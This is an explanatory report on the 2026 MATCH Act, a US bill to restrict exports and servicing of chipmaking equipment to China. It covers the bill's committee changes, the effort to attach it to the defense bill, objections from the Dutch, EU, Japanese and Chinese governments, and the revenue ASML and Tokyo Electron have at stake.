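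The usual estimate of the ASML service revenue at stake is $1–1.5 billion, IO+ reports, while the bill as a whole could put up to $9 billion of sales in China at risk. The division that services and upgrades installed machines brought in about €3.29 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or 28% of ASML's sales, according to Faisal. If the estimate for China is annual, China provides roughly a tenth of that division's revenue or less. ChinaTalk's figure of as much as 25% of a company's income from servicing tools in China can't be right for ASML, though it is close to the share that ASML earns from servicing worldwide. Service income is steadier than machine sales, which rise and fall with orders.

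A servicing ban could expose the toolmakers to penalties in China as well. Under decrees issued in 2026, China could severely punish a foreign company for breaking a contract in order to obey another country's sanctions, IO+ reports. If ASML had promised a Chinese fab several more years of maintenance, it might have to break either American or Chinese law. China could also retaliate more widely, for example by further limiting exports of critical raw materials to the United States and Europe.

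## The bill's path through Congress, April to December 2026

Michael Baumgartner rewrote the MATCH Act less than three weeks after he introduced it, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the new version on April 22, 2026. The new version gave allied governments more time, automatically covered fewer tools and companies, and no longer required officials to refuse every license. Supporters then tried to pass the bill as part of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal 2027. On December 8, it was still uncertain whether the NDAA would include the bill.

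### The committee vote

The House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 36 to 8 to send the bill to the full House, according to its *Foreign Affairs Markup Summary* (2026). The summary doesn't name the eight opponents or give their reasons. Scott Perry, a Pennsylvania Republican, proposed and then withdrew a change to the new version of the bill.

The committee approved 22 bills that day, most of them about export controls, and ten passed with no votes against. Only two drew more opposition than the MATCH Act. One would restrict exports related to synthetic biology (30–14), and the other would let the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy propose export rules to a review board (25–19).

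Several of the other bills took up Select Committee recommendations that the MATCH Act had left out. The committee voted for bills to pay and protect whistleblowers (43–1), to help BIS hire experts (42–2) and to station more export-control officers abroad (41–3). It also voted 43–0 for a bill requiring the State Department's intelligence bureau to report on how well the chip controls on China were working.

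Brian Mast, the committee's chairman, said on the day of the vote that without these tools "China can't make their own chips" and probably couldn't for years (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act*, 2026). That overstates what the bill could do, because SMIC would keep the machines it already uses to make 7 nm chips. Michael McCaul, Mast's predecessor, also spoke for the bill in committee (Rep. Michael McCaul's office, *McCaul Advocates for Stronger Export Controls at Foreign Affairs Committee Markup*, 2026).

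The Select Committee on China had recommended passing the MATCH Act a week earlier in a new report, *Buy What It Can, Steal What It Must*, according to the committee's *Moolenaar Backs House Committee's Passage of Export Control Legislation*. By June the House bill had 19 Republican and 9 Democratic cosponsors, up from five of each at its introduction, according to AIP.

### What changed in the text

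Baumgartner offered the new version as a substitute, an amendment that replaces a bill's entire text. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026) differs from the April 2 bill on most of the points that had worried toolmakers:

| | Bill as introduced | Substitute |
|---|---|---|
| List of tools and facilities due | Day 60 | Day 90 |
| American rules and verdict on allies due | Day 150 | Day 240 |
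| Latest date for the verdict, with an extension | Day 240 | Day 300 |
| Applications to export | Policy of denial | Presumption of denial |
| Applications to service tools | Policy of denial | License required, no explicit policy of denial |
| Tools covered by type | Immersion lithography, cryogenic etch, cobalt deposition, and deposition and etch for through-silicon vias | Immersion lithography |
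| Other tools in 3B993 | Covered unless officials exempt them | Covered only if officials add them |
| Chipmakers covered by name or legal citation | Huawei, Hua Hong, SMIC, CXMT, YMTC | SMIC, CXMT, YMTC |
| Fabs linked by shared owners or joint research | Covered | Not covered on that ground alone |

The committee also adopted a further amendment by Baumgartner on a voice vote, so the text it approved was not identical to the substitute.

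The extension gave allies three more months, during which China could also stockpile machines. At the 2024 rate, ASML could deliver about 74 immersion machines to Chinese fabs before the deadline if officials used the full extension, up from nearly 60 under the original bill.

The new dates also conflict. By day 180, officials must certify to Congress that all the restricted exports and servicing need a license, but the American rules that would create many of those requirements aren't due until day 240. To meet both deadlines, officials would have to finish the rules two months early.

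Other changes would make the controls easier to impose on an uncooperative ally. The substitute lists the methods officials could use, including ending the exemptions for allied countries, restricting American components and issuing guidance under General Prohibition 10, as the Select Committee had suggested for servicing. BIS would have to write to the chief executives of foreign toolmakers and component makers, explaining the new rules and the penalties for breaking them.

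Officials would also have to consider adding certain components to the country-wide list, including lasers, optics, deep ultraviolet light sources and electrostatic chucks, which hold a wafer in place during processing. If they left one off, they would have to explain why and certify that the government had no information suggesting it belonged there.

### Cryogenic etch and the other dropped tools

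The substitute keeps the ban on immersion lithography by citing the part of 3B993 that covers less advanced machines, without applying that entry's overlay limits. ASML's NXT:1980i would therefore still be banned throughout China. The substitute also still covers everything under 3B001 and 3B002.

The revised bill no longer names cryogenic etch tools, which cut the deep holes in flash memory. The original bill required officials to include these tools in its restrictions. Lam, Tokyo Electron or another maker could still lose sales of them to China if officials decided that China had no comparable machine in high volume.

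This was a smaller concession than it looks. The fabs with the most use for cryogenic etching make flash memory with many layers, and a fab that makes flash with 128 layers or more counts as advanced. The substitute would apply a presumption of denial to everything such a fab buys, unless the fab was already in China and belonged to a foreign company. YMTC is also covered by name. The change would matter more if an unlisted fab bought the machine for simpler memory and then upgraded its production or passed the machine on. The Select Committee had complained about this weakness in entity-based controls.

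Tools for through-silicon vias, the vertical connections in stacked memory, may be a bigger gap. A plant that only stacks and packages memory chips made elsewhere might not count as a maker of advanced chips. It could then buy those tools unless they fell under 3B001 or 3B002, or officials added them to the list.

The rest of 3B993 is probably worth more to an American company. For the Lam etcher going to a privately owned fab that makes 28 nm car chips, the original bill would have required BIS to refuse the sale unless officials took the etcher off the list. Under the substitute, Lam could make the sale without a license unless officials put the etcher on the list, so any delay or disagreement among the departments would favor Lam.

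The substitute also lets companies and the public give officials information confidentially during the yearly review. A toolmaker could use this process to show that a Chinese rival already sells a comparable machine. The substitute drops the rule that would have frozen the comparison on the day the bill became law, so officials could consider later Chinese progress.

### Hua Hong and the fabs linked to Huawei

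The original bill could cover a fab because of a former owner, a sister company or a research partner. The substitute covers a facility only if it makes advanced chips in a country of concern, belongs to a Chinese toolmaker, or belongs to SMIC, CXMT or YMTC. The last criterion also requires that American end-user or end-use controls already applied on January 1, 2026.

Hua Hong would benefit most visibly. It still couldn't buy an NXT:1980i, but its older fabs could buy a dry lithography machine or a basic etcher that officials had left off the list. Any of its plants that made advanced chips would remain covered.

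SwaySure, Pengxinxu and Huawei's own fabs would be covered if they made advanced chips, but no longer because of who owned them. Officials would therefore have to know what those fabs were producing, which the original ownership rule had not required.

The changes also help Samsung and SK Hynix, whose existing fabs in China could now test a Chinese company's new etcher without becoming covered facilities. But the substitute still leaves unclear whether the exemption for foreign-owned fabs covers servicing.

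### Licenses for servicing

The substitute would still require a license to service a tool in a covered facility, but it drops the requirement that BIS refuse every application. BIS could, for example, allow ASML to repair an immersion machine at SMIC, or Tokyo Electron to maintain an etcher on one of SMIC's older lines.

How often it would do so is unclear. In the day-180 report, officials would have to certify that they review servicing applications "under the same standard". The preceding clause sets a presumption of denial for exports, so the phrase could extend that presumption to servicing. It could also mean only that the American and allied governments must treat applications alike. If Congress intended a presumption of denial, most of the original servicing ban would survive, although applicants could argue for an exception.

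That makes BIS's licensing policy more important under the substitute than under the original bill, because an administration could use it to allow a great deal of maintenance or almost none.

### What the American toolmakers won

Bloomberg Law's *AI Export Control Measures Aimed at China Gain Steam in US House* reported on April 23, 2026, that industry had raised concerns before the vote about new limits on tool shipments. The changes that helped the toolmakers can be identified, but the committee's summary and Mast's statement don't attribute any change to a company or trade group, so those documents don't show which ones the toolmakers obtained.

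Two provisions closely match what the American companies had long argued. Under the first, nothing in the law directs officials to adopt unilateral controls that allies don't match in practice. The second bars officials from using an extension in a way that would leave allied controls weaker than American ones or harm American companies' technological lead over allied companies. Both address the complaint that Lofgren and Padilla made on behalf of Lam and KLA in 2024, and that SEMI makes generally.

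These provisions could also weaken the bill. The substitute requires the Commerce Secretary to publish rules for American equipment by day 240, whether or not the allies have complied. An American toolmaker could cite the clause on unilateral controls to argue that the rules must wait until its foreign rivals face the same limits. Supporters could answer that the bill already deals with those rivals, because officials would have to extend American controls to any ally that failed to act. If officials did so promptly, neither American toolmakers nor their rivals would have much of an advantage.

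Foreign companies benefited from other changes. ASML has the most to gain from licensed servicing, and the longer deadlines help Tokyo Electron as much as Lam. Dropping Hua Hong helps every company that sells to it. These changes suggest that Baumgartner was trying to reduce opposition from several groups, not only the American toolmakers.

As the bill narrowed, less American revenue was at risk. Applied Materials, Lam and KLA earned $19 billion from China in 2025. At that level of sales, even the original bill would have cost them less than $19 billion a year because of its exemptions.

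Under the substitute, the new losses could be much smaller, because American companies already need licenses to supply many of their Chinese customers. The clearest additional losses would be sales that BIS still licenses to SMIC's subsidiaries and sales to any older CXMT production lines that existing controls don't cover.

The largest uncertainty is how many tools officials would add to the country-wide list. If they added most of the etching, deposition and inspection machines that unlisted fabs buy, the American companies could lose billions of dollars a year. If they added few, the substitute would mainly make Dutch and Japanese companies follow limits that American companies already face. Some American toolmakers might then gain, because Tokyo Electron could no longer sell to the customers they had lost.

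### Into the defense bill

Congress has passed an NDAA every year for more than half a century, so sponsors often attach bills to it that might never get a vote of their own. Baumgartner prepared the MATCH Act as an amendment to the House version of the NDAA. His draft, dated June 16, used the substitute's terms, including the presumption of denial for exports to covered facilities, instead of the original bill's stricter language (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026).

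Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* that by mid-July, lawmakers were trying to put three export-control measures into the NDAA. These were the MATCH Act; the AI Overwatch Act, which would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class AI chips to China for at least 18 months; and the Chip Security Act, which would require ways of detecting whether advanced chips had been diverted after export.

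The Chip Security Act would not track chipmaking tools, although the Select Committee had recommended tracking their location. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) explains that the Commerce Department could choose among several methods for tracking chips, including location checks and periodic inspections.

China was a major subject in both chambers' versions of the defense bill. *China competition looms large in 2027 US defence bill* (The Star, August 6, 2026) listed Taiwan, AI and supply chains as the main themes of the House and Senate proposals. The full House had passed its version by October 15, when *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared it with the version the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved.

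The two chambers then had to agree on a single text. Supporters of the MATCH Act had to settle the differences between its House and Senate versions. They also needed the consent of lawmakers outside the armed services committees, because the act concerns export controls.

### The administration while the bill was pending

Bloomberg Law reported the day after the committee vote that it expected objections from the White House as well as industry. It noted that the Trump administration had so far avoided significant new curbs, even as members of both parties became more willing to impose them.

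Nvidia, with White House backing, successfully lobbied in 2025 to have the Gain AI Act, a related bill on AI chips, removed from that year's defense package, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Republican Senator Jim Banks later accused Nvidia of spending $5 million to fight his bill. That campaign concerned chips, so it is little guide to what the toolmakers spent, but it showed that Congress could drop a provision from the defense bill late in the negotiations.

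By late April 2026, BIS had privately restricted tool sales to at least one Hua Hong plant, but later in the year it extended the suspension of the Affiliates Rule.

Trump's talks with Xi Jinping made some of the bill's supporters uneasy. On September 23, as Democrats pressed Trump on his dealings with Xi, Senators Chuck Schumer, Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim held a news conference about the two leaders' meeting (Roll Call, *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet*, 2026). Kim was a lead sponsor of the Senate MATCH Act, and Schumer was a cosponsor. The substitute would give Trump more room than the original bill to offer China concessions on servicing licenses and the equipment list in a trade deal.

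### Scott's endorsement and Gallego's warning

Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the chip measures on December 3. It was the first time he had signaled support for them, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). His committee handles export controls in the Senate.

Faisal reported on December 4 that Scott had agreed to attach all three bills and that his was the last approval needed, since House and Senate leaders had already agreed. Warren, a senior Democrat on the Banking Committee, also backed all three. Negotiators expected to release the defense package as soon as that week.

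Faisal's description of the MATCH Act differs in part from the version the House committee approved. He wrote that toolmakers such as ASML would need American permission to service restricted tools, which agrees with the April substitute. But he wrote that allies would have 150 days to align their controls, as in the introduced House and Senate bills, rather than the substitute's 240. Negotiators may have combined the softer rule on servicing with the original deadline, or Faisal may have taken the number from an older text. The difference matters to the Dutch and Japanese governments, which would have to change their own rules within that time.

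Scott agreed to the package shortly before his committee questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about export controls. Huang acknowledged that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China. The smuggling gave lawmakers a new reason to pass the package, but it directly concerns only the two bills about chips and is not evidence that anyone was diverting etchers or lithography machines.

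At the hearing, Banks argued for passing the legislation immediately. In remarks his office released on December 6, he described export-control measures by several senators, including Pete Ricketts, the MATCH Act's Senate sponsor, as "baked into" the defense bill. He also said that more than 60% of Americans opposed sending China the most advanced chips. In the survey he cited, 57% supported strict limits on such sales, while 64% wanted chip trade policy to prioritize preventing a Chinese military advantage in AI, according to IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026). Those questions covered chips and trade policy, not chipmaking equipment.

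Scott sounded less certain than Banks. In a Fox News interview on December 7, he said that three major bills "could" accompany the next legislation the president signed, according to EconoTimes' *Scott Seeks Nvidia Board Testimony as Lawmakers Examine How Chips Reached China* (2026).

A day later, IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported that Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona, had warned that the MATCH Act was too broad and might not make it into the defense bill. Lawmakers would have to amend the act first, and if they ran out of time, they might not consider it until 2027. He still expected enough support in Congress to keep restricting China's access to advanced chip technology.

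Gallego's warning doesn't necessarily contradict the agreement Faisal described, because leaders can agree to include a bill before they agree on its wording. The MATCH Act had already changed a great deal since April. But as of December 8 its place in the NDAA was not secure. Congress hoped to pass the defense bill before the end of the year. If it did not pass the MATCH Act in that bill or another, H.R. 8170 and S. 4281 would expire with the current Congress in early January 2027, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

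## Objections from the Netherlands, the European Union, Japan and China

The Dutch government has lobbied against the MATCH Act since at least June 2026. By the end of November, the European Commission and five other EU governments supported the Dutch position. The Europeans object mainly to American officials deciding what a European company may sell from Europe. China objects to the controls themselves, and has adopted rules under which it could punish foreign companies for obeying them.

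### The Dutch campaign

In late June, Dutch cabinet members were in Washington to discuss the bill for the second time in a short period, according to NL Times' *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (2026). That month the Netherlands also joined Pax Silica, a US-led group that coordinates chip and AI supply chains and tries to reduce reliance on Chinese technology. The government hoped that joining would show Congress that the Netherlands was a reliable partner and that ASML needed no further restrictions, according to Darroch's *Trade minister Sjoerdsma to fly to US to lobby against Match Act* (2026).

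The campaign became more urgent once lawmakers tried to attach the bill to the NDAA. Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, the minister for foreign trade, told parliament on November 26 that this had made the bill much more likely to pass soon. His main priority was to get it removed, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026).

The Dutch government accepts export controls on ASML as long as it writes them itself. Its foreign ministry holds that each country sets its own export rules and that extraterritorial measures are "unacceptable between partners" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, citing Politico). Sjoerdsma has said that the Netherlands decides its own export policy and that Dutch companies decide for themselves where to export. The part about companies isn't quite true of ASML, because the Dutch government has never let it ship an EUV machine to China and has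 also restricted exports of its best immersion machines since 2023.

Sjoerdsma also thinks the proposed controls are too broad. He told parliament that they went "far, far too far" and that ASML might be unable to do business in China at all (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*). That is the worst case, because under both the original bill and the April substitute, ASML could still sell dry lithography machines to some Chinese fabs unless American officials added them to the list.

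Dutch Foreign Minister Tom Berendsen criticized unilateral measures with extraterritorial effects during a visit to Beijing on November 25. A week later, Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill "extremely unwise", according to People's Daily's *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026). The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten calls US MATCH Act chip restrictions 'extremely unwise'* (2026) reported that he was standing beside the French president, Emmanuel Macron, in Paris at the time.

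The Dutch parliament wrote directly to Congress, arguing that Washington risked undermining the technological advantage it wanted to protect, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026). On December 4 Jetten announced that the cabinet would send its own letter (Nieuws.nl's *Kabinet waarschuwt VS voor beperkingen ASML* (2026)). Sjoerdsma then cut short a visit to Qatar to spend two days in Washington later in the week of December 7.

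He has also said that if the lobbying failed, the Dutch government would ask the Trump administration not to enforce the law (Stan, 2026, *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage*).

### Brussels and the other member states

Sjoerdsma took the matter to a meeting of EU trade ministers on November 30. Xinhua, citing Politico, reported that Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed him. Germany has a stake because two of ASML's key suppliers, Zeiss and Trumpf, are German. Several ministers raised the bill with Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, who joined by video. The French trade minister, Nicolas Forissier, was more cautious in public and said France would wait to see what Congress decided.

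Maroš Šefčovič, the EU trade commissioner, said after the meeting that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed", and offered to deepen coordination with Washington "on an equal footing". His concerns were about the act "as currently discussed", which left room for a version that Brussels could accept. The EU also said it shared Washington's security aim, according to *EU warnt USA vor Zwangsmaßnahmen gegen Chipausrüster* (2026), a dispatch from the German news agency dpa-AFX.

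Šefčovič called the EU's existing controls "effective" and insisted that there was "no leakage", according to Euronews' *EU tells Washington not to impose its China chip restrictions on Europe* (2026). If he meant that ASML obeys European rules, the Select Committee's findings don't contradict him. But the committee objected to what those rules allow, and they allowed ASML to sell nearly $3 billion of equipment and services in 2024 to buyers already on American lists. SMIC also made its 7 nm chips on ASML machines. The claim of "no leakage" is harder to defend for parts, since Chinese fabs have reportedly bought ASML components on secondary markets.

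The United States and the EU may have less of a common aim than the EU suggests. *New US Chip Controls Squeeze Europe* (Reiners, 2026) argues that European governments have no interest in undermining China's AI sector, and that the EU even benefits from Chinese competition with closed American models. Reiners sees room for a deal in which EU countries coordinate better and do more to reduce their dependence on China, but he warns that coercing them would strengthen anti-American politicians in Europe.

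Europe could also pay more for memory chips. CXMT and YMTC rely heavily on ASML, and CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* argues that disrupting the two companies would raise prices during a severe shortage. Memory prices had already risen by about 90% in the first quarter of 2026, and the European Commission was planning to triple the EU's data-center capacity within seven years. The United States, which accounts for most of the demand for AI memory, would also pay more.

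Brussels was weighing retaliation by the time the ministers met, according to The Hague Insider's *Netherlands wins EU backing against US MATCH Act as Brussels weighs retaliation* (2026). Sjoerdsma had told parliament that if the bill became law, he would work with the EU to limit its effects and consider countermeasures, according to a Reuters report cited in Ma's *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML* (2026). An obvious countermeasure would be the anti-coercion instrument, which Laurens Dassen had proposed using in 2024. It lets the EU respond to economic pressure with tariffs or limits on access to public contracts.

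Using it would be a big step for governments that depend on the United States for their defense. CSIS thinks Europeans may fear that refusing to follow American controls would bring more tariffs, or lead Washington to withhold weapons and intelligence. The Commission runs EU trade policy, but each member state enforces its own export controls, so only the Dutch government, not Šefčovič, can promise Washington that ASML will stop selling a machine.

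### Japan's quieter position

Japan's position has received far less coverage, although the bill would restrict Tokyo Electron and stop Nikon from selling immersion machines to China. CSIS says Japan and the Netherlands have taken significant, often discreet steps to keep their toolmakers from supplying advanced Chinese fabs, while trying to limit retaliation from Beijing. An American law would make those steps public and compulsory. Both governments prefer multilateral agreements, and Trump's remarks about Japan have made closer cooperation harder to justify to Japanese voters.

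Japan has good reason to avoid attention. In June 2026 China cited national security when it put 20 Japanese organizations on its export control list and another 20 on a watchlist (Hsiao, *China adds 40 Japanese entities to export control and watch lists*, 2026). In September Japan protested against new Chinese controls affecting trade in a key chipmaking chemical (ABC News, *Japan protests as China slaps new measures against exports*, 2026). Neither measure was a response to the MATCH Act, but they mean that Japan's chip industry is already exposed to Chinese trade controls and that adopting the American controls would open a further dispute.

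CSIS also raises the legal objection that neither Japan nor the Netherlands can impose controls on goods outside the Wassenaar Arrangement, a voluntary agreement among 42 countries on exports of arms and dual-use goods. Wassenaar works by consensus and Russia is a member, so if this were strictly true, neither country could ever match the American list. But both countries introduced national controls on chipmaking tools in 2023. Japan announced its controls at the end of March and applied them in July. The Dutch government announced its controls in March and applied them in September.

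Those timetables suggest that a willing ally could meet a 240-day deadline, and perhaps a 150-day one, but they exclude the months of negotiation before either government agreed to act. The MATCH Act would also call for much broader controls than those of 2023, including limits on servicing and on sales of ordinary items to named companies, which may require new legislation.

### The revenue at risk

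Estimates of how much ASML depends on China differ because its sales elsewhere are growing quickly and because sources count different things:

| Company and period | Estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| ASML, 2024 | 36% of revenue from China | Select Committee |
| ASML, 2025 | 27% of revenue from China | CSIS |
| ASML, 2025 | nearly a third of revenue from China | Politico, via Stanciuc |
| ASML, as of November 2026 | about a fifth of annual revenue from China | Reiners |
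| ASML, as of October 2026 | up to $9 billion of sales at risk | IO+ |
| ASML, forecast for 2028 | revenue 10% lower | JPMorgan, via Darroch |
| Tokyo Electron, fiscal 2024 | 44% of revenue from China | Select Committee |

The two figures for 2025 may differ because one counts only machines and the other includes servicing. A fifth of sales can still be more money than a third if the total is large enough. ASML sold nearly €12 billion of machines and services in the third quarter of 2026, so at that pace a fifth would be more than €9 billion a year, in the same range as the $9 billion in IO+.

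JPMorgan lowered its forecast in the week before December 7 because it expected Chinese demand for ASML's less advanced tools to disappear if the restrictions took effect. The cut equals only about half of China's current share of revenue. The bank may expect that share to shrink by 2028 anyway, or other customers to buy some of the machines. A 10% loss would be serious for the largest Dutch company, but it is hard to reconcile with lawmaker Nicole Maes's claim, reported by Xinhua, that the bill would be "disastrous for ASML".

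China has also begun to reduce these sales itself. In December 2025 it introduced a rule that fabs should get at least half their equipment from Chinese suppliers, according to CSIS. Samsung and SK Hynix received one-year waivers to import DUV machines for their Chinese fabs. Chinese toolmakers can meet only about 1% of the country's need for lithography equipment, so the rule threatens ASML less than it threatens companies that sell etchers and deposition tools.

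Tokyo Electron is more vulnerable than ASML, with or without the MATCH Act. The Select Committee's figures imply that the company earned about $5.8 billion in China in fiscal 2024. About $3 billion of that came from companies that were on American restriction lists by February 2025 and their affiliates. The $3 billion is a rough guide to what the bill could put at risk, because the bill covers many of the chipmakers on those lists. Tokyo Electron could lose more if officials restricted its machines throughout China, and less if BIS licensed some of the servicing.

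### The sponsors' reply

The bill's supporters answer that allies can avoid American jurisdiction by adopting equivalent controls. They argue that without the threat of that jurisdiction, American toolmakers would keep giving up sales that foreign rivals could take, as Lam did at YMTC.

The Dutch government does not consider talks a negotiation if one side has already decided the result. The original House bill supports this view, because it allowed allies only to comply or ask for more time. The Senate bill leaves more room for diplomacy.

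John Moolenaar, the Select Committee's chairman, has tried to persuade the Dutch that the controls would benefit them too. He told the newspaper *Het Financieele Dagblad* that China would use ASML's machines to develop its own industry and eventually squeeze out ASML and its peers, IO+ reported. But Roger Dassen, ASML's finance chief, said in October that limiting sales would only make Chinese rivals develop their own tools faster, according to Stanciuc.

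China's rule on domestic equipment supports Moolenaar's view of what Beijing intends. It doesn't show how soon China could do without ASML, or whether ASML is better off selling there until then. If Chinese companies still make only 1% of the lithography equipment the country needs, ASML could have several profitable years left there.

Fairness to American companies is a weaker argument for restricting ASML, which has no serious American competitor in lithography, so a ban on its immersion machines has to be justified by the chips they can make. According to IO+, Dutch critics also point out that the US government let Nvidia sell advanced chips to China in return for a quarter of the proceeds. That makes it harder for Washington to argue that the Netherlands should forgo sales in order to slow Chinese AI. The AI Overwatch Act, in the same package, would address part of this complaint by banning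 sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China.

### Could Washington enforce its rules on ASML?

BIS could claim jurisdiction over any ASML machine because of the chips inside it. The Dutch government rejects such claims in principle, but ASML would have to decide whether to risk breaking American law. The company earned roughly 16% of its revenue in the United States in 2025, according to CSIS, and has thousands of employees there. It already applies for American licenses when it thinks it needs them, as it did in 2023 and 2024 for its repair subsidiaries in China.

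BIS could also block ASML's supply of lasers from its American subsidiary, Cymer. ASML might then turn to the Japanese laser maker Gigaphoton, but only if Japanese and American export controls allowed Gigaphoton to sell to it.

American officials would have trouble using their harshest penalties against ASML, the only company that sells EUV machines. The factories that make Nvidia's processors depend on those machines, so cutting ASML off from American parts entirely would damage the supply of AI chips for American companies. A fine or a ban on particular components is a much more credible threat, and would probably be enough.

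Washington has used a foreign direct product rule this way before. In 2020 BIS extended the rule to chips made abroad for Huawei with American technology. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that made Huawei's best processors, stopped supplying it that September. Seagate, an American hard drive maker, kept selling to Huawei, arguing that its foreign-made drives fell outside the rule, but agreed in 2023 to pay a $300 million penalty.

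The Huawei rule therefore worked on TSMC, the supplier it targeted. It also left Huawei looking for a manufacturer in China, and in 2023 SMIC made the 7 nm phone chip that first led lawmakers to ask about chipmaking tools. Taiwan's government did not campaign against the rule, a difference from ASML's case that could matter.

American pressure alone has usually been enough to get the Netherlands to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China. The Dutch government blocked ASML's first sale of an EUV machine to China in 2019 under heavy American pressure, IO+ writes. The government criticized American restrictions in 2023 but introduced its own that year and has tightened them several times since, according to Stan. The bills' sponsors can cite this history to argue that pressure works, while the Dutch can reply that they cooperated without a law to compel them.

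The EU could try to stop its companies from complying by using its 1996 blocking statute, which forbids them to obey certain foreign laws that extend to Europe. The EU added American sanctions on Iran to the statute in 2018, after Trump restored them, but most large European companies left Iran anyway because they valued the American market more than Iran's. ASML has more at stake in China than most of those companies had in Iran, but it would still have to choose between the Chinese market and access to American technology, which it needs for every market.

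Enforcement may depend more on the White House than on ASML. Reiners expects the president to have discretion over how aggressively to apply the law, and Trump wants good relations with Xi Jinping. CSIS says that BIS has lost many of its experienced staff, including people who negotiated earlier agreements with allies, and has cut back its officials' contact with foreign governments. But a promise not to enforce the law would give ASML limited protection, because a later administration could be more hawkish, so ASML's lawyers would probably advise it to comply.

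### China's rules and its leverage

Beijing has criticized the bill in general terms. Chow reported that in July, when lawmakers were preparing to put the MATCH Act and two chip bills into the NDAA, Liu Chang of the Chinese embassy in Washington said China opposed adding "negative content about China" to the draft. Liu warned against "arbitrary disruption" of global supply chains and told the United States to stop "hobbling" Chinese companies.

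The foreign ministry went further in November, when it responded to an American rule about Chinese companies' remote access to AI chips. Its spokesperson Guo Jiakun spoke of "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction" and said that China would do what was necessary to protect its interests. People's Daily repeated his words in an article about the MATCH Act, and Beijing would probably describe the act in similar terms.

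China already has legal means to respond. On April 7, five days after Baumgartner introduced the House bill, the State Council issued regulations against "unlawful" extraterritorial jurisdiction. They allow countermeasures when another country's measures violate international law and harm China's sovereignty, security or development interests. The timing was probably a coincidence, since governments rarely write such rules in five days. According to CSIS, other regulations issued that month, on supply chain security, brought export controls and anti-sanctions provisions into a single framework.

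None of these rules mentions the MATCH Act, but they would apply most directly to a company that broke a Chinese contract to obey it. Beijing could target ASML's staff and repair center in China. If American and Dutch controls ended most of ASML's sales there, Chinese penalties would have less effect on the company, and Beijing would have more reason to put pressure on the Netherlands or the EU instead.

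In the fall of 2025 the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned company based in the Netherlands that makes simple chips for cars and other products. CSIS attributes that decision partly to American pressure connected with the Affiliates Rule. China retaliated, and within weeks the resulting chip shortage shut down Honda factories in Mexico.

Beijing could retaliate more broadly by restricting rare earth exports. Reiners writes that when it did so in 2025 in response to American trade measures, European companies lost supplies too. He expects that if Washington forced ASML to stop servicing its machines in China, Beijing would be willing to punish the Netherlands to discourage other countries from siding with the United States. China has suspended the rare earth restrictions it announced in October 2025 but could bring them back.

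Retaliation against Europe would also weaken the governments now lobbying against the bill with arguments that suit Beijing, at a time when the EU is already developing new trade measures against Chinese overcapacity. China therefore has a reason to hold back while Congress is deciding, but it would have less reason to if the Dutch government adopted the American controls.
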